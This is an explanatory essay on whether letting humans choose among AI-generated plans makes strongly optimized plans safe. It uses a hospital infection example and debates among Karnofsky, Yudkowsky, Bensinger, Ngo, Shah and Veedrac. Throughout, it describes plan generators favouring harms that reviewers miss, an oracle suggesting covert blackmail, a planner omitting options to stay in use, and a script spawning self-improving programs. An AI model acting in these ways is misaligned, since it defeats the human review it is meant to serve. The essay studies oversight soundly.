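# Does human choice make strongly optimized AI plans safe?

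## What it means for an AI to propose plans and a person to choose

An AI system can search for ways to reach a goal without acting on them. It writes plans, a person reads them and picks one or none, and people carry out the chosen plan. This arrangement seems cautious because the AI takes no action itself and a person must approve any plan before it is used. People who study the risks of very capable AI have disagreed about how much safety it provides since at least 2012, when Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell argued for building powerful AI as a "tool" on the model of Google Maps, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) answered with his *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*.

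### Three roles

The plan generator is the AI system that searches for plans and outputs some of them. The reviewer is the person who reads the output and accepts one plan or rejects them all. Someone other than the generator or the reviewer often executes the accepted plan.

Suppose a health authority wants to halve the number of hospital-acquired infections among its patients within a year. It gives the task to a plan generator, and its medical director is the reviewer. Nurses, cleaners, admissions staff and records clerks will carry out whatever plan she accepts, but most of them will see only their own part of it, such as a new reporting form that a clerk has to fill in.

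A plan is a written sequence of actions for achieving a stated result. One of the hospital plans might be to move patients with resistant bacteria into single rooms, audit hand-washing every week, take catheters out a day earlier, and retrain the staff on the three worst wards. MIRI's 2023 essay *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* uses the word more narrowly, for action sequences that push the world into a state that is hard to reach. Its example is inventing a fast-running emulation of a human brain. The essay also counts thoughts and text outputs as actions, so by its definition a generator that only writes is already acting.

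A plan that prepares for every possible turn of events branches until it is too large to write down, as Nate Soares, also of MIRI, pointed out in the comments on the online post *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*. Even a chess program can't list all its moves before the game starts. So for a messy enough task, Soares argued, a generator that doesn't fail will either propose putting some reasoning system in charge while the plan runs, or ask for fresh observations and return one step at a time. In the hospital example, the main line of such a plan would be "every Monday, send the ward data to the system and carry out its instructions". By approving that one sentence, the medical director would hand over a year of decisions. The three roles are clearly separate only if the plan is more or less complete when she reads it.

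### How the generator ranks plans

In September 2021, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky held a written conversation over two long sessions about what planning is and what makes it dangerous. Ngo, the more optimistic of the two, pressed Yudkowsky on whether a system could make superb plans without being a dangerous agent. Yudkowsky described the underlying problem abstractly, as a search that feeds candidates into a function that gives their results, feeds those results into a function that scores them, and looks for candidates with high scores.

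For each candidate plan x, the generator forecasts what would follow if people carried x out. A scoring rule s turns this forecast, r(x), into a number called the plan's score, and the generator keeps the plans for which s(r(x)) is highest. For the health authority, the score could be the forecast fall in recorded infections after twelve months, or it could be the chance that the medical director approves the plan. A generator that ranks plans by the chance of approval will favour plans that read well.

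A side effect is a consequence that the score neither rewards nor penalizes. In the formula, it is anything in r(x) that s ignores, so two forecasts that differ only in their side effects get the same score. For example, very sick patients catch infections more often than others do, so a hospital that turns them away will lower its infection count, which is what s measures. Those patients then go without treatment, but the plan loses no points for this side effect.

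An instrumental subgoal is a step that helps with almost any goal, such as gaining resources or control. Some of the hospital plans begin by moving all infection records into one office controlled by whoever runs the plan, which makes it easy to narrow the definition of an infection or count inconvenient cases late. The same first step would help a plan for shorter waiting times or lower costs, because those figures also come from records. It raises s(r(x)) for many choices of s. MIRI calls such steps "convergent instrumental strategies" and gives the examples of gathering as many resources as possible and eliminating potential threats.

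Optimization strength is how far the search goes beyond a typical plan towards the highest-scoring ones. A generator that drafts one ordinary plan and stops applies no optimization. One that scores a million plans and keeps the top ten has cut the number of plans by a factor of 100,000. Commenters on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* measured the rarity of good plans in bits, with each bit halving the number of plans. Finding a one-in-a-hundred plan takes about 7 bits, and finding a one-in-ten-billion plan takes about 33. Keeping ten plans out of a million takes about 17.

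### A million hospital plans

Suppose the health authority's generator can draft one million different plans and is equally likely to draft any of them. Suppose also that 1,000 of them (0.1%) contain a serious hidden harm. Some of these reach the target by turning away the sickest patients, and others by first getting control of how staff record infections. If the generator drafts one plan at random and the authority carries it out, the chance of harm is 0.1%. A list of ten random drafts has only about a 1% chance of containing at least one harmful plan.

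But the authority wants the best plans, so the generator scores all million drafts and shows the ten with the highest scores. Turning away the sick and controlling the records both raise a plan's score, so five of the ten are harmful. A plan picked at random from those ten has a 50% chance of being harmful, five hundred times the chance for one picked at random from all million.

Harmful plans are as rare in the pool as before, and 995 of the 1,000 harmful ones are never shown to anyone. But different plans now make the list. A harmful plan has a 5 in 1,000 chance of making it, while a harmless one has a chance of about 5 in a million. The harmful step therefore makes a plan about a thousand times more likely to reach the medical director.

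The generator does most of the choosing. Narrowing a million plans to one takes six tenfold cuts. The generator makes the first five, leaving ten plans, and the medical director makes the last. Wentworth's character in the dialogue is referring to this when he says that "the hard part lives in the choosing of the plans", by which he means the search through all possible plans, not the final decision.

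The 50% figure applies to a reviewer who can't tell the ten plans apart. A reviewer who spots every hidden harm can reject five plans and still have five good ones to choose from. There are also options between generating a random draft and searching for the highest-scoring one. A quantilizer, for instance, picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of the plans that people would ordinarily write.

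All these numbers are made up, and the result depends most on the disputed one, five out of ten. If harmful steps had no bearing on the score, the top ten would contain a hundredth of a harmful plan on average, like any other ten. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* takes the opposite extreme for very ambitious tasks. It argues that if you drew a plan at random from all writable plans that would achieve something like fast brain emulation, with shorter plans weighted more heavily, executing it would very probably kill everyone. That conclusion depends heavily on what you draw from. One commenter on the LessWrong copy wanted to start instead with a random draw from the simple network configurations that do well in training. The essay itself grants in a note that random sampling is not a particularly good approximation of machine learning.

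The task matters as well as the pool. Commenting on the Wentworth dialogue, Ngo tested the argument that successful plans tend to be unfriendly on several tasks. The argument plainly fails for beating a grandmaster at chess, but he was willing to concede it for taking over the galaxy. He then asked why it should also hold for curing cancer or founding a billion-dollar company, and found no answer in the dialogue. Halving hospital infections is another intermediate task for which it is unclear whether the argument holds.

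### Who acts, who wants the outcome, and what picked the plan

People who argue about this arrangement often run three questions together, and the hospital case helps to pull them apart.

The hospital staff carry out the plan. During the 2021 conversation, Soares guessed that many listeners would be holding on to the distinction between a planner, which describes plans that would work if somebody executed them, and the frightening kind of AI, which executes them itself. Yudkowsky agreed that this difference is real, but added that the planner is "only one line of outer shell command away" from the frightening kind, meaning that an operator could pipe its output straight into a program that carries the plan out. Who acts therefore depends on how people have connected the system, and they can change that without altering the planner. Human execution still adds a check, because an admissions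 nurse can refuse to send a dying man home, which a script would not do.

The health authority wants fewer infections, but the generator may not want anything. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* discusses a passage in which Karnofsky describes a system that scores different possibilities and displays its conclusions, with no overarching "want" behind them. A pure search fits that description because it ranks plans by the score it receives and has no goals about what happens after it outputs them. Other generators might have goals of their own. If training had left the hospital's generator with the goal of staying in use, for example, it might leave out a cheap plan that would make further planning unnecessary, and the medical director would never know the plan existed.

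Yudkowsky's time machine example, from his conversation with Ngo, shows that a machine can cause harm without wanting anything, at least if its search is perfect. He imagined a malfunctioning time machine that outputs whatever will in fact lead to more paperclips later. It has no mind and can't care about paperclips or people, but if its builders' deaths would lead to more paperclips, its outputs can still bring those deaths about. The example doesn't show how often a weaker search would find a lethal output, which we would need to know to assess a real generator.

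That leaves the process that picked this plan out of all possible plans. When Ngo suggested a system that only writes plans down for people to look at, Yudkowsky asked, "By what criterion is it selecting the plans that humans look at?" The random draft and the draw from the top ten differ only in how the plan is picked. In both cases, the same hospital staff act, the health authority wants the outcome, and the generator wants nothing. Yet the risk is 0.1% with the random draft and 50% with the draw from the top ten.

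Some of the selection can happen long before anyone asks for a plan. Yudkowsky gave the example of a cat catching a mouse. Much of what the cat does looks like the replay of stored patterns, with no visible search through alternatives, but the patterns all help it catch the mouse because past failures adjusted them until they did. A plan generator could work the same way. If its developers adjusted it after each of a million low-scoring hospital plans, it might now write a single plan without considering alternatives, and that plan would still reflect the earlier selection. Counting only the alternatives the generator considers when asked would badly underestimate its optimization strength.

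Some people think a human chooser removes little of the danger, because the danger arises during the search, before the reviewer reads anything, and a harmful step is harmful whoever carries it out. Others think the chooser removes much of it, because a system that only displays options, and leaves a person free to reject them all, lacks most of what makes an AI dangerous. A third group thinks the risk depends on which pool the plans came from, how they were scored, how strongly they were optimized, and whether the planner has goals of its own.

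## The case that the danger lies in the plan itself

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger and others who think a human chooser removes little of the danger have very ambitious tasks in mind, well beyond halving hospital infections. They have made parts of their argument in several essays and conversations. In full, it runs:

1. Any result that is hard enough to reach, such as a fast-running emulation of a human brain, takes knowledge and technology that could also do enormous harm.
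2. Gathering resources and removing threats make almost any hard plan likelier to work. Most plans that would work therefore include such steps, and at the necessary scale those steps kill people.
3. No score will mark down every harmful plan unless it takes in everything people value.
4. A harmful plan does the same damage whether a machine or a person carries it out, and whether or not the system that found it wanted anything.
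5. The AI systems that can find such plans will pick them in a way that is closer to a random draw from all working plans than to the way people plan.
6. A person reading the plans can't reliably tell which ones are harmful.

Conclusion: letting a person choose the plan and carry it out removes little of the danger.

Premises 1 to 4 are about plans, results and scores in general, so their truth doesn't depend on whether anyone builds a plan generator. Premise 5 is a forecast about machine learning, and whether premise 6 holds depends on the task, the system and the reader. So you could accept the first four and still reject the conclusion, for example because you expect AI systems to propose much the same plans as people do.

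### A device that wants nothing

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) is about an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, that has no mind. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time until events turn out the way the user specified. The paperclip time machine he described to Ngo in 2021 works on a similar principle.

The user sets a reset probability for each outcome. If the pump resets 99% of the time when a coin lands heads and 1% of the time when it lands tails, tails becomes 99 times as likely as heads. In general, the chance of outcome x is proportional to p(x) × (1 − reset(x)), where p(x) is the probability of x without the pump.

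In the story, the user sits in a wheelchair outside a burning building while their mother is inside. The pump can't take instructions in English, so the user scans a photograph of her and sets the pump to make a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

Suppose, for illustration, that a firefighter has a one-in-ten chance of carrying her 30 metres away, and the gas main has a one-in-a-million chance of exploding and throwing her 300 metres. If the pump lets time continue in one of every billion tries that move her 30 metres and one of every hundred that move her 300 metres, the explosion becomes a hundred times as likely as the rescue. With a gentler setting that lets time continue in half of the 30-metre tries and all of the 300-metre ones, the rescue would be 50,000 times as likely as the explosion.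 The harm comes from optimizing very strongly for distance, which leaves out almost everything the user cares about.

Forbidding explosions doesn't help much, because the mother then falls from a second-story window and breaks her neck. The user also cares about burns, trauma, and to some extent the family dog. Yudkowsky concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

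The pump has an Emergency Regret Button, with a reset probability close to 1 for any future in which the user presses it. The button does not guarantee the user a veto. A burning beam crushes the user before they reach it, and this future fits the setting just as well as one with nothing to regret. Ranking plans by their chance of approval has a similar weakness, since a plan can score well because its harms are hard to notice.

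Yudkowsky thinks people underestimate the problem because they never consider the plans they would find appalling. He gives the example of early biologists who expected that selecting for small populations of animals would lead the animals to restrain their breeding. When experimenters tried it, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females.

In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky objected to people citing the essay as a claim that AI would fail to understand human values. He had meant that a system's goal would have to include a great deal. A plan generator could correctly predict that the medical director would hate a plan's results and still rank that plan first if her feelings didn't affect the score.

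The story, though, leaves out the step that matters most to the question of human choice, which is a person reviewing the plan before it is carried out. The pump picks an outcome and brings it about at once, so nobody can read "rupture the gas main" and reject it. Like the paperclip machine, the pump shows that a search can do harm without wanting anything, but it doesn't show that a human chooser adds little safety.

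### A planner that only makes suggestions

Karnofsky's 2012 proposal does leave the choice to a human. He described his "Google Maps AGI" in a few lines of pseudocode. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks.) The program ranks all possible actions by their predicted outcomes, as the hospital's generator ranks plans, and reports the top one to the user instead of performing it.

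In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky called four parts of this design "magical", meaning only that Karnofsky hadn't said how they work. The program has to understand what the user wants, predict consequences, search without trying every possibility, and explain what it found. Explaining is harder than it sounds. If you asked Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, why you should move a pawn, the full answer would be a tree of billions of move sequences.

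Suppose users tire of taking answers on trust and change the score to reward reports they can understand. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, Viliam_Bur, to show what could then go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system reports that the patient will die soon, that this is unavoidable, and that the report is 99.999% reliable. The patient then decides to die at once, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

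Here the score rewards accurate predictions, whether or not the outcome is good. If it rewarded good outcomes regardless of accuracy, a false report could score highest because of what the user would do after believing it. If it rewarded happiness, the highest-scoring report might be one that persuades the user to take drugs.

Only the patient acts in this example, and nobody forces the patient to do anything. The harm comes from reading the report. The power to reject plans doesn't protect a reviewer from this kind of harm, because she has to read a plan before she can reject it.

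Yudkowsky didn't claim that any one of these failures was certain. He objected that "Just make suggestions—don't do anything!" is "just more English" until someone turns it into a program. He also admitted that he hadn't got far in working out exactly what people gain, and how much, when a human approves an AI's suggestion. So his reply gives good reason to think that a machine that only makes suggestions can do serious harm, but he doesn't estimate how much safer it is than one that acts.

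### A plan drawn at random

In a 2023 essay for MIRI, Bensinger made the clearest case that most working plans are harmful. The random draw from all writable plans for fast brain emulation comes from that essay, and he gives three reasons why executing the drawn plan would very probably kill everyone.

Brain emulation is so hard that success usually requires a lot of new knowledge and technology, which could also be used to do many other dangerous things. A plan is also more likely to succeed if it includes instrumental subgoals such as gathering resources and eliminating threats. People are both resources and threats. A plan could use our bodies for other purposes, along with the food, water, air and sunlight that keep us alive, and we might build a rival AI that executes a different plan.

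The last reason makes the plans lethal, but only at a very large scale. A laboratory that buys up microscopes and computer chips also gathers resources, without killing anyone. Bensinger allows that some successful plans are harmless but thinks the vast majority are not. He doesn't calculate the proportion, and critics dispute whether we can learn much from counting plans.

The draw favours shorter plans, which helps to explain why the task has to be hard. One standard scheme halves a plan's weight for every extra bit it takes to write down. Suppose the instruction "first take control of all available resources" adds 10 bits. Plans with the instruction start with about a thousandth of the weight of plans without it, so they will dominate the draw only if it makes success more than a thousand times as likely. That could happen when almost no plan works, since the instruction might raise the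 success rate from one in a trillion to one in a million. But if one plan in ten already works, no instruction can raise the success rate more than tenfold, which is too little to offset the extra 10 bits.

Bensinger's argument so far is not about AI, since he places the danger "in the task itself". Applying it to real systems requires a separate premise. He thinks machine learning is on track to produce things more like randomly sampled plans than like the plans of "a civilization of human von Neumanns", after the mathematician John von Neumann. He is claiming only that random plans are the closer match of the two.

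He thinks we trust ambitious plans because the ones we know were weak or came from human brains with broadly similar values and ways of thinking. He doesn't think training on human text will make an AI system's plans human enough, because a system can predict people without being like them, just as it can model clouds well without being a cloud.

Yudkowsky's 2012 reply has an example that supports the same conclusion. Nobody can solve every Rubik's Cube in 20 moves or fewer using ordinary human planning. Researchers took about 30 years to develop a program that could, and it uses a different method from the one people use. A planner that beats people at hard problems may also need methods that people don't use, and its plans may then look unfamiliar.

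Premise 5 has the weakest support of the six. Bensinger offers an analogy and an explanation of why we trust human plans, but no measurements of how closely any model's plans resemble human ones.

### Looking for the harmless ones

John Wentworth, who works on how to get AI systems to do what people want, made a related argument in a conversation that the LessWrong writer Raemon paraphrased in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*. Wentworth argued that it takes fairly few bits to specify a process that pursues a goal by working out which actions lead to it, but a great many to specify human values. So if you ranked all possible plans for curing cancer by how likely they are to work, most of the promising ones would set up such a process and acquire resources, usually in ways that are bad for people.

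Under the halving scheme, if a description of what to protect takes 1,000 bits, plans that leave it out start with 2^1000 times the weight of plans that include it. But this comparison applies to plans that put some goal-seeking process in charge, as Soares expects plans for messy tasks to do. A fixed list of ordinary steps, such as moving infected patients into single rooms, can be harmless without describing human values.

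Raemon imagined an optimistic researcher who replies that they will inspect the plans and reject the unfriendly ones. Raemon doubted the researcher could identify them, and added that they would have to read a lot of plans to find a good one. Wentworth thinks many people picture asking for 100 plans and finding about half of them reasonable. At that rate, the researcher would read two plans on average to find a reasonable one. If only one working plan in a billion were harmless, and each took ten minutes to read, the search would take about 19,000 years on average.

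In one commenter's example of such a plan, a player asks an oracle (a system that only answers questions) how to beat a chess grandmaster. The oracle tells the player to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went, then come back for more instructions. The grandmaster takes the question as a hint that the player knows about his affair, so he tries to lose gracefully, and the player may never know that the polite question was blackmail.

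Raemon had attributed the danger to inner optimizers, goal-seeking processes that training might unintentionally create inside a model. In response, Wentworth argued that an oracle has the same problem, because it too has to find a cancer cure that isn't hostile to human values. They didn't settle whether training the oracle to give only reasonable-seeming plans would help. Raemon thought this might instead produce plans that hide their harm.

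Yudkowsky was blunter in November 2021, when he objected to a draft summary of his views. The draft said that a system that states plans without executing them would be an improvement, though not a big one. He replied that it is no significant improvement if the plans are meant to be powerful enough to save the world when humans carry them out. If the plans are too weak for that, he thinks the system is about as useful as a rock. On this view, the people who carry out a powerful plan give it the same reach that would make a machine frightening if it acted on its own.

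### Paperclips by tomorrow

Bensinger's argument uses a random draw, and Yudkowsky's uses a pump that searches perfectly. A writer who posts as Veedrac tried to avoid both in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), a story about a very good text predictor. The predictor has no wants and no memory between runs, and it can do only about ten seconds' worth of human thought at a time.

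Suppose you ask an AI model for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and its answer is to buy them online. You ask for a better way, and it writes a short computer script. The script queries the model for ideas, queries it again for code to implement each idea, and runs the code. You read the script, understand it and decide not to run it.

Veedrac then asks what would have happened if you had run the script. It might have crashed or placed a pile of orders, or one run of the model might have detected that the runs were poorly coordinated and written code to fix that. In the worst case, programs multiply across the available computers, one branch starts keeping shared records and shuts the others down, and the result is a self-improving system that maximizes paperclips and kills everyone. The model wrote the script because calling a language model was an easily available method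 that would plausibly work, not because it had a hidden motive. Veedrac concludes that the danger lies in the plan itself and that "an agent merely actualizes this danger."

The worst version needs a long stretch of code to work without human correction, and Veedrac offers no evidence of how likely that is. The script is more convincing because it is a sensible answer to an ordinary question, and running it would turn a system that only writes text into part of a system that acts. Still, the user reads the script and doesn't run it. Veedrac accepts that refusing is easier when no intelligent agent is trying to persuade you. One commenter was less confident about other users, and expected somebody to build a tool that runs such code at the press of a button.

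Later in the story, you restrict the model to giving advice on a paperclip factory that people will build. It helps you invent self-replicating nanotechnology, which makes an excellent factory and stays entirely under your control. But you now own a machine that could kill everyone if somebody sent it the wrong string of bits. You switch the machine off and ask the model only for improvements to existing technology. Computers get much better as a result, and somebody else uses them to build a dangerous AI.

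The factory example challenges human choice as a safeguard more than the script does, because people chose the plan, carried it out and kept control of the result, and the plan needn't have contained a single harmful step. A reviewer who looked only for harmful steps would have approved it, but might have refused after asking what else the finished factory could do. The example therefore shows that review should be broader, not that it is useless. Human planners can create the same problem. As Veedrac points out, nobody discovered DNA as part of a plan to end the human race, yet biology has made engineered viruses feasible.

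### Whether agency and optimization come apart

In the comments on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, Veedrac described agency as a way to use power rather than mainly a source of it. A dog is an agent because it has goals and acts on them, but this doesn't make it dangerous. A strongly optimized thing can be dangerous without being an agent.

One reader objected that most extremely optimized outputs are harmless. Measuring a piece of wood to the precision of an atom may require dangerous capabilities, but the result is a number on paper. Veedrac agreed that the number is harmless, because the range of possible answers is narrow. The shortest program that would carry out the measurement has far more room for harm, and a plan is more like that program than like the number.

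Another comment suggested why there is so much room. People can live only while a huge number of conditions, such as the oxygen in the air and the virulence of viruses, stay within narrow ranges, and very precise or extreme results in one respect tend to need extreme conditions somewhere else. Veedrac added the example of a baseball, which gives off radiation if it moves fast enough.

The sharpest criticism was that Veedrac had started from an intuition, built elaborate explanations around it and then phrased it as an argument. Elsewhere in the thread, Veedrac had agreed that a reasonable takeaway from the post was that agency is independent of optimization power. The critic thought this claim was clearly false on any reasonable definitions. Executing a plan takes thought, as writing one does, so the critic found it misleading to picture a finished plan that only needs an agent to carry it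 out.

Veedrac answered that the model in the story produces its steps one at a time, on demand. Thinking of a good next action, given what has happened so far, is different from being the agent that takes it. The critic admitted not reading the post very carefully, but maintained the objection.

Veedrac's answer works as a matter of definition, since a chess program can name a strong move in every position while a person moves the pieces. But that doesn't show that developers can train a system to be that good at messy real-world tasks without also giving it goals of its own. If they can't, systems without goals would be weaker than Veedrac assumes, and the strong ones would be dangerous because of their goals rather than the plans themselves.

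A medical director who approves an AI's plan one step at a time may accept a step that looks harmless on its own, even though she would have refused the whole plan.

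## The case that a human chooser removes much of the danger

Holden Karnofsky accepted that a very capable planning system would be dangerous, but he thought some forms would be more dangerous than others. He compared a machine that shows you its best plan with one that carries out the plan as soon as it finds it. In that comparison, even a mediocre reviewer is worth having, because the second machine has no reviewer.

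### What Google Maps shows you

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, about the organization later renamed MIRI, Karnofsky (2012) began with Google Maps, which people already used. It considers several routes, scores each one on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one on a map. You can then print that route, send it to your phone, or change some settings to see another. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect tricks from such a program, because nothing in it works towards getting you to take the route.

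Karnofsky wrote out the difference between a tool and an agent as two short sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action A would do most to raise some quantity P, given a set of data D. An agent then executes A. A tool instead summarizes the calculation for the user, showing A, its probable intermediate outcomes, and other actions that would also give high values of P. Karnofsky thought that in most or all modern software, programmers could separate the calculation from the step that follows it, and so could choose which second step to write.

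This extra information could determine which plan the hospital's medical director chooses. Suppose the top plan moves all infection records into one office. The tool would also show her that recorded infections will drop in the first month, before any ward has changed how it treats patients. That would give her a reason to ask what the office is for. The list of runners-up might include a plan with nearly the same score that leaves the records where they are.

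The display can also reveal side effects that the score ignores. An agent would act on the score alone, but a tool can print the forecast, including the number of very sick patients the hospital would turn away. This works only if the generator has forecast that number and the director finds it in the report. A full forecast of a year in a large hospital would be far too long to read, so the director would have to rely on a summary, which might leave the number out.

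Karnofsky had worked out much of this a year earlier, in emails with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute. The pseudocode for his "Google Maps AGI" comes from that exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Its last line calls a reporting function, which would break the chosen action into parts and show predictions for different times and under different assumptions. When Tallinn cited *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Karnofsky replied that its analysis applies well to an AI meant to bring about an outcome, but that his was "simply designed to report".

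Unlike the user of the Outcome Pump, the user of a reporting system would read about the gas main before it exploded, and could ask again, adding that the mother must survive. They would still need to recognize a bad answer, but that is often much easier than describing everything they value in advance.

Karnofsky cared about this because he believed that complex plans usually fail without feedback. He put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 90% if the institute built an all-powerful agent, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument that its goal was safe. With a tool, people could test a proposed goal before building anything that acted on it, by asking the tool what would best achieve the goal and reading the answer.

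Tallinn worried that a system might cause harm while calculating its answer, for example by turning the whole planet into computing hardware. A person reviewing the output could not prevent that. Karnofsky's design avoids this by running on fixed hardware with fixed data. If more data would help, the tool reports what people should collect and why. That is a reasonable answer if the program works as Karnofsky described, but Tallinn remained worried about the prediction function, which the design mostly depends on and which nobody knew how to write.

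Karnofsky also doubted that a very intelligent system could predict individual people precisely, since we can't predict even an insect that well. If he was right, it would be hard for a generator to tailor a plan to one director's blind spots. But tailoring may be unnecessary, because a summary that misleads most directors will probably mislead her too.

He told Tallinn that such a tool would be "an enormously dangerous entity" because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. He worried more about somebody using it to take over the world than about the machine acting by itself. He thought it would be safe with a well-meaning user who accepted checks and restraints from other people.

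Tallinn said that somebody could easily connect such a system to a program that carries out its answers, a point Yudkowsky later made to Ngo. Karnofsky agreed that this was probably true. He had compared it to hooking up your car to Google Maps, which he thought no reasonable person would be tempted to do. Companies have since put driverless cars on the road that follow a computed route, so the comparison is less reassuring now than in 2011. Tallinn also expected groups with rival systems to want theirs to spend less time waiting for a human.

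### Shah's higher threshold

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a more modest claim in a November 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, after summarizing the debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky for his *Alignment Newsletter*. Shah strongly agreed that reasoning about how to bring about consequences is a major source of danger, and that plans with a very large impact require it. He thought that having an AI only state plans, without executing them, raises the level of intelligence at which the problem leads to extinction but doesn't solve it.

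His reason was that people would have to carry out the plan. It could cause extinction only if it were complicated enough that they didn't realize it was leading to an outcome they didn't want. A plan that an agent carries out itself wouldn't need to be that complicated.

Shah claims that a system would need more intelligence to cause extinction through people who meant no harm than to cause it by executing its own plans. A system between those two levels of intelligence would cause extinction if it acted on its own, but not if it could only advise such people. It is hard to see how causing extinction through people could take less intelligence, as long as a system acting on its own can do whatever people can do. A plan that people must approve has to meet an extra condition, which can't make deadly plans easier to find.

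It is harder to say how far apart A and B are, but the gap should be wide for plans that people can follow step by step and narrow for plans they have to take on trust. Yudkowsky gave Shah the example of a system that builds nanomachinery by sending megabytes of instructions to tiny manipulators, which lay trillions of atoms in place. Nobody could check what all those instructions were for. If people would carry out such a plan anyway, a harmful step doesn't have to be disguised, and B is barely higher than A. People can follow the hospital's plans much more easily, because a nurse knows what it means to take out a catheter a day early and a clerk knows what a reporting form is for.

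Shah also needed B to be above a third level, at which an AI is capable enough to help people carry out a "pivotal act", Yudkowsky's term for an action that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Shah claimed only that it was "non-trivially probable" that approaches like this one would prevent extinction up to that level, and he didn't put a number on it.

The next day, Shah questioned the idea that a strong plan has to resist correction. His example was a person who becomes far more intelligent and wants to help an alien civilization improve its world. He thought it would be strange to say that this person couldn't write a plan that left the aliens free to correct it. If he is right, a plan can be very effective and still leave the people who carry it out in control. But the planner in his example wants to help, and a pure search has no such motive, so somebody would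 have to design the score to reward plans that people can interrupt.

### What Ngo added

In his September 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Richard Ngo argued that a system might be different in kind, and safer, if it leaves the acting to people. He distinguished working out what would achieve a goal from choosing what to say in order to achieve one. A planner given a description of an imaginary hospital could write an excellent plan for it without trying to change anything in a real hospital.

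Yudkowsky agreed that such a planner was possible in principle and might be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous", but he doubted that ordinary training would reliably produce one. He also pointed out that somebody could describe the real world to the planner as though it were imaginary, and the resulting plans would then be as dangerous as any others.

Ngo expected a system trained mainly to answer questions to lack many of the traits it would need to pursue goals in the world, because its training would do little to develop them. One such trait is the ability to keep track of a project for months. He also thought that people could supply many of the abilities a less general AI lacked. Together, these points suggest that a health authority with capable staff could manage with a weaker generator than an authority that wanted the machine to run everything. The benefit disappears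 if developers train the same system to run long projects by itself.

Ngo also suggested training the planner to output only a short, high-level description. "Take catheters out a day earlier" leaves nurses to work out the details and has little room for a hidden step. Yudkowsky replied that the danger depends on how hard the system has to work to find the plan. He could easily write a program that printed "Hey Richard, go save the world!", which would be short, high-level and perfectly safe, but no help to Ngo. A short description of the catheter plan is useful because hospital staff can supply the details. If a plan is difficult because of details that people can't supply, its description would have to include them to be useful, and so would no longer be short.

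Ngo then asked whether training could make a planner spend 99% of its time on the task and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky thought a system designing nanomachines would still be deadly if it spent that 1% on how to kill its operators. He thought the share would have to be so small that the system never finished working out how to do it.

Ngo said that plenty of people would be willing to use narrow AI to do things that could destroy the world. He was correcting Shah's draft summary, which had him arguing that narrow AI systems could save the world but not destroy it, because people would carry out only the world-saving plans. Karnofsky had the same worry about greedy or malicious users. So the case for a human chooser has to rest on well-meaning reviewers whom other people can overrule.

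### What the human step adds

With a reviewer of that kind, human choice adds at least five things that an agent executing its own plans would lack:

- A second judge, built differently from the generator. The medical director can object to turning away the sickest patients even though nobody wrote that into the task, because her judgment comes from her medical training and her concern for patients.
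- Time to reflect. An agent could start on a plan within seconds of finding it. The authority can spend a month on it and show it to the ward staff, who may notice things the director has missed.
- The option of asking for another plan. Karnofsky's user can add constraints and run the search again, and each rejection helps the authority to see what it forgot to ask for.
- Execution in stages. The authority can try the plan on two wards and stop if the results differ from the forecast. The predictions for different times in Karnofsky's design would tell it what to expect at each stage.
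- Accountability. If the director has to sign the plan, an inspector can later ask her why she accepted it. This gives her a reason to read it carefully, and gives somebody else the power to overrule her.

Eric Drexler's open agency model develops the same idea by giving the proposing, judging and executing of plans to separate systems and people.

None of the five helps with every kind of harm. A trial on two wards would probably expose a plan that turns patients away, because staff would see it happen. It might not expose a plan that does harm only once one office controls the whole hospital's records. And stopping a plan does little good if its first stage has already done irreversible harm.

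### From 50% to 10%

The hospital example gives a rough idea of how much a good reviewer could reduce the risk of choosing a harmful plan, which is 50% when picking at random from the top ten. Suppose the medical director catches 90% of harmful plans and accepts 90% of sound ones. If she reviews 100 plans from lists like this one, 50 harmful and 50 sound, she will accept 5 of the harmful plans and 45 of the sound ones. So 10% of the plans she accepts will be harmful.

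In general, if p is the share of harmful plans among those she reads, m is the chance that she misses a harm, and a is the chance that she accepts a sound plan, the risk of an accepted plan is

pm / (pm + (1 − p)a).

Here p is 0.5, m is 0.1 and a is 0.9. Her review cuts the risk from 50% to 10%, but also rejects one sound plan in ten. A second reviewer with the same success rates would cut the risk to about 1% if the two reviewers' mistakes were independent. If the second reviewer missed exactly the same harms as the first, the risk would stay at about 10%. So it matters that judges differ from each other as well as from the generator.

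A 10% risk is still a hundred times the risk of carrying out one random draft without any review. An authority that accepted ten such plans would have about a 65% chance of carrying out at least one harmful one. That risk may be too high even for a hospital, and accepting it would be reckless if a plan could kill everyone.

The calculation assumes that the director reads a complete plan, that reading it does her no harm, and that she is free to reject everything on the list. Above all, it assumes that the harm is no harder to see in high-scoring plans than in others. The result changes quickly if she catches fewer of the harmful plans on the list while still accepting 90% of the sound ones:

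| Harmful plans she catches | Risk of an accepted plan |
|---|---|
| 99% | 1% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 70% | 25% |
| 50% | 36% |
| 10% | 50% |

In the bottom row, she accepts harmful and sound plans equally often, so her review achieves nothing. We need experiments on reviewing to learn which row is realistic, because we can't work that out by arithmetic.

A reviewer can also do well on ordinary plans and badly on the ones the generator shows her. Suppose the director would catch 900 of the 1,000 harmful plans among the generator's million drafts. If the score is unrelated to how visible a harm is, she should also catch about 90% of the harmful plans on her list. But if the generator ranks plans by her predicted approval, it will favour the 100 harmful plans she would miss, and just five of those would fill half the list.

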